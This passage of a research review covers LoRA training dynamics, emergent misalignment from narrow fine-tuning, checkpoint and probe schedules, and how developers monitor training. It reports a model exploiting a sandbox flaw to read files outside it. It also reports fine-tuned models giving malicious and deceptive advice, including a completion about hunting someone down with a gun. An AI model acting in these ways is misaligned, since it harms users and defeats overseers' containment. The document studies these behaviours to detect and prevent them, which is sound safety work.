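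Raising B's rate therefore has the same effect as raising α, as *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) also shows. A gain from LoRA+ could come partly from a larger multiplier that nobody had tuned. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues retested nine other LoRA variants and found that, once each had a suitable learning rate, all came within 1 to 2 percent of each other and of ordinary LoRA. They did not retest LoRA+, whose reported advantage is about that size. But Hayou and colleagues did tune the shared rate for their comparison, so the criticism applies less to them than to most LoRA papers.

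Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, explain why high ratios often fail. With A₀ for the starting value of A, the adapter's output is

$$BAx = B A_0 x + B (A - A_0)\, x$$

The first part passes through A's random starting values, and the second through what A has learned. Raising B's rate enlarges both. Under the usual starting values, the first part was larger in two Llama models with about 1 and 8 billion weights. Liao and Yu start A's entries smaller by a further factor of √n, which is 64 at width 4,096. Training then remained stable at high ratios, and a ratio near n became a useful starting point for tuning. They also found that the alignment between A's steps and its inputs in real batches varied by module and stage of training, so the full alignment assumed in the table is an idealization.

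A learned B can work well with a random A, although Liao and Yu call the first part noise. *TLoRA* (2026) cites earlier work in which adapters with a frozen A performed about as well as ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that, at a suitable shared rate, A's contribution to each change in the output shrinks as 1/√r, which is about a sixth at rank 32. So with the usual settings, most of the learning seems to happen in B.

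### Where fine-tuning changes a model most

Experiments with adapters also give evidence about where trainable weights are most useful. Thinking Machines put adapters on only the attention matrices, only the feed-forward matrices, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, although the two sets had almost the same number of weights. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't help further. The pattern was the same in a mixture-of-experts model, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems as well as supervised fine-tuning. These experiments don't show how far each block would move if all the weights could change.

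Borodin and colleagues measured how weights moved in their OLMo 2 models, though during continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning proper. Later feed-forward layers changed more than earlier ones on mathematics, instruction data and ordinary text. Attention heads within the same layer changed very unevenly. Some rotated a lot on every kind of data, and others did so on only one kind. These differences between heads were pronounced in a model originally pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and smaller in one pretrained on 20 billion.

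The researchers could undo these changes in up to 60 percent of the heads without a noticeable loss of quality, and undoing them in about 15 percent of the heads improved a 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by up to 4 percent. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. This fits Laubrock's layer swaps, which traced changes in two kinds of answers to early and middle layers, not to the late layers, which change most here. Preference training and reinforcement learning use different losses, so they may distribute weight changes differently.

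### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is a striking example of how fine-tuning can change a model's traits. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

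Schreiber and Goldstein give an example from DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. They prompted it to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Its completion was to end the friendship after training on secure code, but to hunt the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

One explanation is that the model already has a general direction for malice, and strengthening it is an easy way to fit the narrow data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. The low rank of the adapters doesn't seem to be the whole cause. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a study published by the research organisation FAR.AI, still found significant misalignment at high ranks, although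 its results were noisy.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general direction. Before any harmful training, they measured the distance from each of 822 test prompts to the centre of the training prompts in the model's hidden states. The closer a prompt was to that centre, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

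They also compared directions from models trained on different data. In an Olmo model with 32 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by about half on average. These results make it unlikely that every harmful dataset strengthens the same feature, though fine-tuning may still draw on features from pretraining.

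### An abrupt turn in the adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, to find when the model became misaligned. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. This happened in several model families and sizes, and the transition was visible in both the adapter's weights and the model's misbehaviour.

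Their measure of turning compares the adapter's position at step t with its positions five steps before and after:

$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

Here v is A or B written as one vector. On a straight path, the earlier and later positions lie on opposite sides of the current one, so c is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. Because c uses only differences between positions, A's larger starting value doesn't obscure its turns.

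Behaviour may change well after the weights do. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behaviour shifted substantially later than the gradient peaked in size. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, that work found that alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total shift in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

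Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the turn in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. With a single rank-1 adapter, c rose sharply near step 200 of the first phase but did not spike in the later phases. Misbehaviour had already risen soon after the risky training began, and they found no link between its rate and the spike. That comparison is loose because the misbehaviour rates they cite come from a second setup, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

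They also found that the data can easily produce misleading results. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and later risky training no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, risky training made the model misbehave again.

### Sharp and gradual changes in behaviour

Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models from four families, with two random seeds each. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36. By that checkpoint, the model had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment hardly changed until step 8 and then fell sharply.

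This suggests that the model learns the narrow task before it starts to misbehave broadly, but the measured timing depends on the test. A steadily growing effect also takes a while to reach statistical significance, so detecting it late doesn't prove that it started late or suddenly. The sharp fall in the DeepSeek run is better evidence of a sudden change, but only for that run.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a smoother relationship, with misalignment growing logarithmically as training loss fell in most of their combinations of model and dataset. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss.

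Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with loss, not with training steps, so their results are compatible with a sudden change. If the loss drops quickly, misalignment can rise smoothly as loss falls and still appear within a few steps. Their finding suggests that how much the model has learned from the harmful data matters more than the path training took. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with GPT-4o also fits this. Cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 percent of task performance, perhaps because the slower run stopped before the later stage.

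### Could unequal speeds of A and B cause the turn?

A delay in A's learning could plausibly make B change direction partway through the run. B's gradient is the sum over training tokens of the loss gradient at the output, weighted by each token's value of Ax. Early on, A is nearly random, so this weighting is almost arbitrary. Once A has learned to pick out relevant inputs, the weighting changes and B's gradient can point in a new direction.

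The timing is possible but proves little. At width 4,096 and Rao's learning rate of 0.00002, the learned part of A would influence Ax as much as the random part after about 12 steps if the changes to A lined up perfectly with the inputs, and after about 780 steps if they were unrelated to the inputs. Step 200 falls within that range, but so would most steps at which someone might have seen a turn.

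Rao and colleagues saw similar waves in A and B throughout training. This doesn't settle the question either, because each matrix's gradient depends on the other matrix, so a turn in one can cause a turn in both. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate over time, but not separately for A and B. The LoRA+ experiments varied the two rates separately but measured task performance, not misalignment.

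Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, although the experiment would take little compute. Researchers could repeat the rank-1 run with several learning rates for A, including zero, and leave everything else unchanged. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, this wouldn't affect how fast the output changes at first. If A's delay causes the turn, raising A's learning rate should make the turn happen earlier, and freezing A should remove it. If the turn still happened with A frozen, it would need another cause, such as a shift from the narrow solution to the general one. Milsom and colleagues' method, which they have already used to transfer learning rates between adapters of different rank, could also track how much each matrix changes the model's output per step. Testing the model's answers at the same checkpoints would show whether the timing of the misbehaviour changes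 with the timing of the turn.

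## What to measure during training, where and when

Researchers can compare a model's answers with a turn in its weights only if someone saved the model at the right steps. Results so far suggest when to save it, what to log between saves and which layers to probe. Nobody has tested a complete monitoring plan based on uneven learning speeds, so most choices in such a plan are inferences from experiments designed for other purposes.

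### A checkpoint schedule

Take a hypothetical model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers that trains for a million steps of 4 million tokens each. Warmup lasts 2,000 steps, and the developers change the mix of training text at step 900,000. One percent of the run is 10,000 steps. This schedule uses 64 checkpoints:

| Part of the run | Steps to save | Checkpoints | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, then 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 | 11 | Inferred from Pythia's rapid early changes |
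| End of warmup | Every 250 steps from 750 to 4,000 | 14 | Inferred from when Pythia's features begin to form |
| Rest of pretraining | Each about 19 percent later than the last, up to 861,000 | 31 | Inferred from the wide spread of later features |
| Change of data | 900,000, then 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps later | 7 | Inferred from how post-training changed Olmo 3's traits |
| End | 1,000,000 | 1 | Needed as a reference for all the others |

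Thirty of the 64 checkpoints fall in the first 1 percent of the run. With even spacing, the checkpoints would be 15,873 steps apart, and only the untrained model would fall in the first 1 percent. The next checkpoint would come after 63 billion tokens, five times as many as Olmo 3 7B had trained on when its first persona vectors worked. Putting 30 evenly spaced checkpoints in the first 1 percent would require about 2,900 over the whole run.

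Pythia has 154 checkpoints, 12 of them in the first 1 percent of training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses only 20 of the 154. It includes every checkpoint up to step 512, then those at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling up to 128,000, and the final one, so 12 of its 20 are in the first 1 percent. The study also ran every Pythia checkpoint in 32-bit precision, because of a known problem with the 16-bit precision of the original training. A monitoring team should test all its checkpoints at one precision too, so that a numerical artefact doesn't look like a change in the model.

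The closely spaced checkpoints around warmup could show whether a shorter warmup makes events happen earlier. If an event at step 2,000 depends on the accumulated learning rate, halving the warmup should move it to step 1,500, and checkpoints 250 steps apart would reveal that shift.

Log spacing makes the later record coarser. The schedule has no checkpoint between steps 724,000 and 861,000, so researchers could date a feature that formed there only to within 137,000 steps, compared with 16,000 for even spacing. Developers who care about late features, such as humour in Olmo 3, could save both log-spaced and evenly spaced checkpoints. Storage is unlikely to prevent this, since 64 copies of this model take up 0.9 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving full-precision weights and Adam's two running averages raises that to 5.4 terabytes, but it also lets researchers resume training from any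 checkpoint with one learning rate changed to test its causal effect.

Each later stage of training needs its own early checkpoints, because a short fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour within a few dozen steps. Saving a checkpoint at every step is practical when only a small adapter is being trained.

### What to log for each parameter group

Cheap measurements at every step can partly fill the gaps between checkpoints. The simplest is the length of a group's update relative to the length of its weights:

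$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

At a learning rate of 0.0003, a full Adam step changes a hidden weight of 0.02 by 1.5 percent and a normalization gain of 1 by 0.03 percent. This fiftyfold difference comes from the sizes of the parameters, so it doesn't show which group is learning faster. It is therefore more useful to compare a group's relative update size with its own earlier values than with those of other groups.

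A group can also make large updates without getting anywhere. A second curve can detect this by dividing the distance between the weights at two steps by the total length of the path between them:

$$\text{straightness} = \frac{\lVert W_{t+k} - W_t \rVert}{\sum_{s=t}^{t+k-1} \lVert \Delta W_s \rVert}$$

Over 100 steps of equal length, straightness is 1 if every step goes in the same direction and about 0.1 if the directions are unrelated. If a group has large updates and a straightness near 0.1, its updates mostly cancel out.

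Query-key and value-output weights need separate curves, since a single curve for attention would hide any delay between them. The embedding needs separate curves for common and rare tokens, because most batches don't contain the rarest ones. A separate curve for each layer would show whether the lower layers settle first.

He and colleagues propose measuring weight drift in every layer to find out whether each component settles on its own schedule. No one has tested whether the resulting curves would give warning of a new safety-relevant feature. The curves also can't show how much an update changes the model's output. Milsom and colleagues' function-space learning rate does measure this, but they have demonstrated it for separate parameter groups only in a small transformer.

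### Comparing dates between training recipes

As He and colleagues warn, a comparison of two recipes partway through training can reflect how fast each readout develops. The better recipe at that point may have no advantage at the end. Comparing when features form has the same problem. If a new recipe raises one group's learning rate and a feature forms earlier, the feature may have required the same amount of movement in that group as before, and the model reached that amount sooner.

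One remedy is to report each date in tokens and also in accumulated learning rate, calculated separately for each group g:

$$T_g(t) = \frac{k_g}{\eta_0} \sum_{s \le t} \eta_g(s)$$

Here η_g(s) is the group's learning rate at step s, and η₀ is the peak rate of a reference run. The factor k_g corrects for width. It is 1 for the embedding and normalization gains, and the model's width divided by the reference run's width for hidden weights and the readout.

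Suppose the reference run has width 256 and trains every group at a constant rate of 0.001. After 10,000 steps, every group's total is 10,000. A second run has width 4,096 and trains every group at 0.00025. By the same step, its embedding has a total of 2,500 and its hidden weights have a total of 40,000, so its embedding is much less trained than the reference run's and its hidden layers are much more trained. Under μP, both totals would be 10,000.

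If a feature formed at step 10,000 in the narrow run and step 40,000 in the wide one, the embedding's total would be 10,000 both times. We would expect this match if the embedding's learning speed determined when the feature formed, but it could also be a coincidence. Repeating the wide run with a higher learning rate for the embedding alone would test this explanation.

The experiment with slow and fast readouts supports using accumulated learning rate for one group in a 31-million-parameter model. Its use for other groups is an inference. The width correction is even less certain because it assumes that weight updates align fully with their inputs, and Kosson and colleagues found that this alignment soon falls. After the early part of a run, comparing the measured change in each layer's output is safer.

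### Where to place the probes

Most of the evidence favours probes in the middle and late layers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted their persona vectors from layers 16 and 20 of the 32 in Olmo 3, because earlier work had found middle-to-late layers best for steering. Im and colleagues examined individual attention heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia-1.4B, and the heads in layer 13 specialized fastest. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models that behaved alike but had different training histories. The internal differences were close to zero at the first layer and clearest between 45 and 90 percent of the way through the network.

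In the hypothetical 32-layer model, probes at layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 would cover this range, and one on the final hidden state could be compared directly with the readout. These positions are inferred, because none of the three studies tested where a safety-relevant feature first forms. An occasional probe in an early layer would also be worthwhile, since Laubrock traced one change in models' answers to early layers.

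Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe, because directions rotate during training. Keeping an older probe running alongside it would show how much.

The untrained network is the baseline. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets to complete. A linear probe on the untrained model already explained 86 percent of the variation in nesting depth, so that result is not evidence of learning. The probe's success at predicting the distance back to the last unclosed bracket rose from 3 percent to 68 percent over training, which is evidence of learning.

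He et al. count a word category as readable from the readout once a probe's accuracy has been at least 55 percent, and at least 5 percentage points above its accuracy at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row. The same rule would suit safety-relevant features.

### Interpreting a probe and the model's answers together

A probe on the final hidden state is most informative next to the model's own answers to the same prompts. For harmful requests, the prompt could ask whether a request is dangerous, and the test would compare the scores of "yes" and "no" on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests. The four possible combinations support different conclusions:

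| Probe | Model's own answers | What we can conclude | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At baseline | At chance | This test found no sign of the feature | More examples and other layers |
| Above baseline | At chance | The information is present, but the answers don't reflect it | A later checkpoint's readout |
| At baseline | Mostly correct | The probe has failed | Retrain the probe |
| Above baseline | Mostly correct | The information is present and the answers reflect it | Remove the direction and test again |

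The first combination is weak evidence that a feature is absent. The model may represent the feature in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

The second is the most likely to cause trouble for a safety team. Suppose that at step 1,500 the probe is right 90 percent of the time, up from 60 percent at step 0, while the model's answers are at chance. If the readout from step 3,000 gets 85 percent of the answers right from the step-1,500 hidden states, and the result survives the rotation check, the step-1,500 readout was limiting the model's accuracy. If the later readout is also at chance, 50 percent, the model may favour one answer too strongly, or its hidden states may have to change before any readout can use them. An ordinary delay in learning can produce the whole gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, so the gap by itself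 is no evidence that the model is concealing something.

During a live run, the team has to wait for the next checkpoint before it can interpret the current one, because the later readout doesn't exist yet.

A failure in training the probe explains the third combination. The difference between the readout rows for "yes" and "no" is itself a linear probe, so if it sorts the requests correctly, a working probe exists that training didn't find. This argument doesn't apply to a probe in a middle layer, where the information may not yet be in linear form.

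The model may rely on a different direction from the one the probe found, even when the probe's results agree with the model's answers. Ji and colleagues tested this for nested brackets. They identified 24 directions that represent which brackets are open and removed them from the outputs of the components that update this information. The model's accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

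### The local learning coefficient

A probe can find only a feature that someone has thought to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) needs no such list. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions, and it measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly varying factor,

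$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the LLC. Suppose ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the loss depends on a single weight as w², the range of acceptable values shrinks tenfold, so λ is 1/2. If it depends on the weight as w⁴, the range shrinks about threefold, so λ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect, λ is 0. Two weights that matter only through their sum have a combined λ of 1/2, as if they were one. The LLC is thus a kind of count of the directions the data constrain.

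Researchers estimate it by letting the weights wander at random near a checkpoint w*, with a pull towards low loss and another towards w*, and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big)$$

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the loss limits the wandering.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. But they identified what formed in each stage by running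 separate tests for structures they already knew about, so in an unfamiliar model a plateau would show only that something had changed.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of each head in the same kind of model by varying only that head's weights. Heads with the same role had LLC curves of similar shape. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule such as induction ended with low values, while heads that had memorized many token sequences ended with high ones. A low value therefore doesn't mean that a head is unimportant. The researchers trust the order of their estimates more than the values, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. The method also assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through a run.

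Later studies applied these methods to larger models. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters across training. As a check, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher LLC tolerated less rounding, and the relationship was almost linear over much of training. The estimates therefore contain information about a large model, but one number for a whole network can't show when a particular feature formed. The estimates are also sensitive to the sampling settings, which Urdshals and colleagues name as a main limitation.

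Ji and colleagues give reason to be cautious about finer measurements. They examined all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints, and compared the curvature of the loss around each component with the effect of removing it. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced the component's own effect with the median for all components. A jump in one component's curvature therefore mainly shows that the whole model is changing.

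At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked components in much the same order as the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64 on the bracket task. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Ji and colleagues also found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, so it was no longer measuring the area immediately around the checkpoint.

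A simpler measurement worked much better. It tracks how sharply the model's predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up and down. Changes in this sensitivity correlated at 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, which is expected because removing a component means scaling its output to zero. The measurement needs only two extra forward passes per component on a test batch, and it is probably the best component-level signal to log. However, it can miss a role that several components share. Removing all eight heads in Pythia-1B's first layer together had far more effect than the eight separate removals suggested.

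Susceptibilities, a related set of measures, estimate how a component would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one example. *Embryology of a Language Model* tracked them for each attention head through the training of a 3-million-parameter model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated them for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. Grouping tokens with similar susceptibilities gave 510 recognizable clusters, such as brackets in mathematical functions. Half of these clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M. The tokens also stayed clustered in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

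*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied susceptibilities to the largest model so far, a reward model with 9 billion parameters that scores answers for use in training other models. It used them to set the weight of each training example, then retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on questions where the worse answer was longer or more elaborately formatted, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent where the better answer was. The same weights also reduced the bias toward length and formatting in models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. The method also helped trace an unwanted change on safety questions to a small class of training examples. Susceptibilities might therefore help find the data responsible for a new feature after a probe has detected it, though nobody has tried this during pretraining.

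| Signal | Largest model | Largest model followed through training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of a whole model | 6.9 billion | 6.9 billion | One sampling run per checkpoint |
| LLC of each attention head | 1 billion | 3 million | One sampling run per head and checkpoint |
| Curvature around each component | 1 billion | 1 billion | Over a million random directions for 154 checkpoints |
| Susceptibilities | 9 billion | 3 million | 16 to 40 H200 chips at once in the Pythia study |

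### What developers say they monitor

Developers' published accounts focus on what models do during reinforcement learning and deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation to examine the model's tool use, available reasoning and whole sequence of actions. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

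OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as its Sol model. The requirement covers any use with tools for the stronger Astra. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the activity it covers. Pretraining is exempt because the model only predicts existing text and takes no actions.

The company also says it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets different safeguards for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release.

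Anthropic reports that it found no deliberate underperformance, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception when monitoring Claude Mythos 5.1. During external testing, however, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Such an error could cause a sudden change in a probe's results, so a training log should record changes to the monitoring system as well as to the model.

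### Whether early dates help with safety decisions

When a feature forms may matter less than how strongly the model activates it. If Olmo 3 is typical, an alarm for the first appearance of a malice direction would go off early in every ordinary pretraining run, and developers would learn to ignore it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that how well a checkpoint wrote in character when prompted didn't track how strongly its persona vector could steer it. A model may be able to portray malice, and be easy to steer towards it, without showing any on ordinary prompts.

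A more useful quantity would be the average position of hidden states along the malice direction, measured at every checkpoint on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. A rise after a change of data or during reinforcement learning would be worth investigating, though any threshold for doing so is untested. When a direction forms still matters, because a monitor based on it can't work before it exists, and developers who want to add safety data before a trait forms need to know how early to add it.

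Probes also give false alarms. Testing for 50 features in five layers at 64 checkpoints takes 16,000 tests. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false positive, about 160 will be positive even if no feature has formed. Requiring three successive positives would remove nearly all of these if the errors were independent, but the checkpoints share test prompts and much of their structure, so the real reduction would be smaller. The problem is worse for a classifier that checks every token. One false alarm per 100,000 tokens means 10,000 false alarms in a billion tokens, so OpenAI runs further automated checks on alarms before paging anyone.

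The main reason to save and probe checkpoints during pretraining is to learn what causes a feature to form. An early checkpoint that can barely write a coherent sentence is no danger to anyone, and many of its features won't last, so developers have some reason to test only the finished model, which is the one people will use. But probing the checkpoints takes little compute. Testing 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens at each of the 64 checkpoints means processing about three tokens for every million in the training run. In reinforcement learning with tools, testing during training also matters for safety, because a model can do damage before anyone has tested the final version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment.

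Tests of a finished model's answers can also miss the effects of its training history. Yang and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful answers, then gave all the copies the same safety training on 1,000 examples. Afterwards, all the copies had attack success rates close to zero on a standard set of 320 harmful requests.

The researchers then converted each model's hidden states into lists of the 20 words they most resembled. While refusing harmful requests, copies with the harmful history had more listed words naming a harmful goal or a means to it than copies without that history. The average gap was at most 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The researchers then trained all the copies on harmful examples. At all three model sizes, the attack success rate initially rose faster in copies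 with the harmful history.

These experiments show that models that refuse alike can still differ internally in a way that affects later training. The experiments are weaker evidence that the word lists can predict which model is more vulnerable, because Yang and colleagues examined that link only in a supplementary analysis and had only three training runs per size. They also compared the models only after safety training. Probing checkpoints throughout that training would show whether it gradually reduced the internal difference or changed only the answers.
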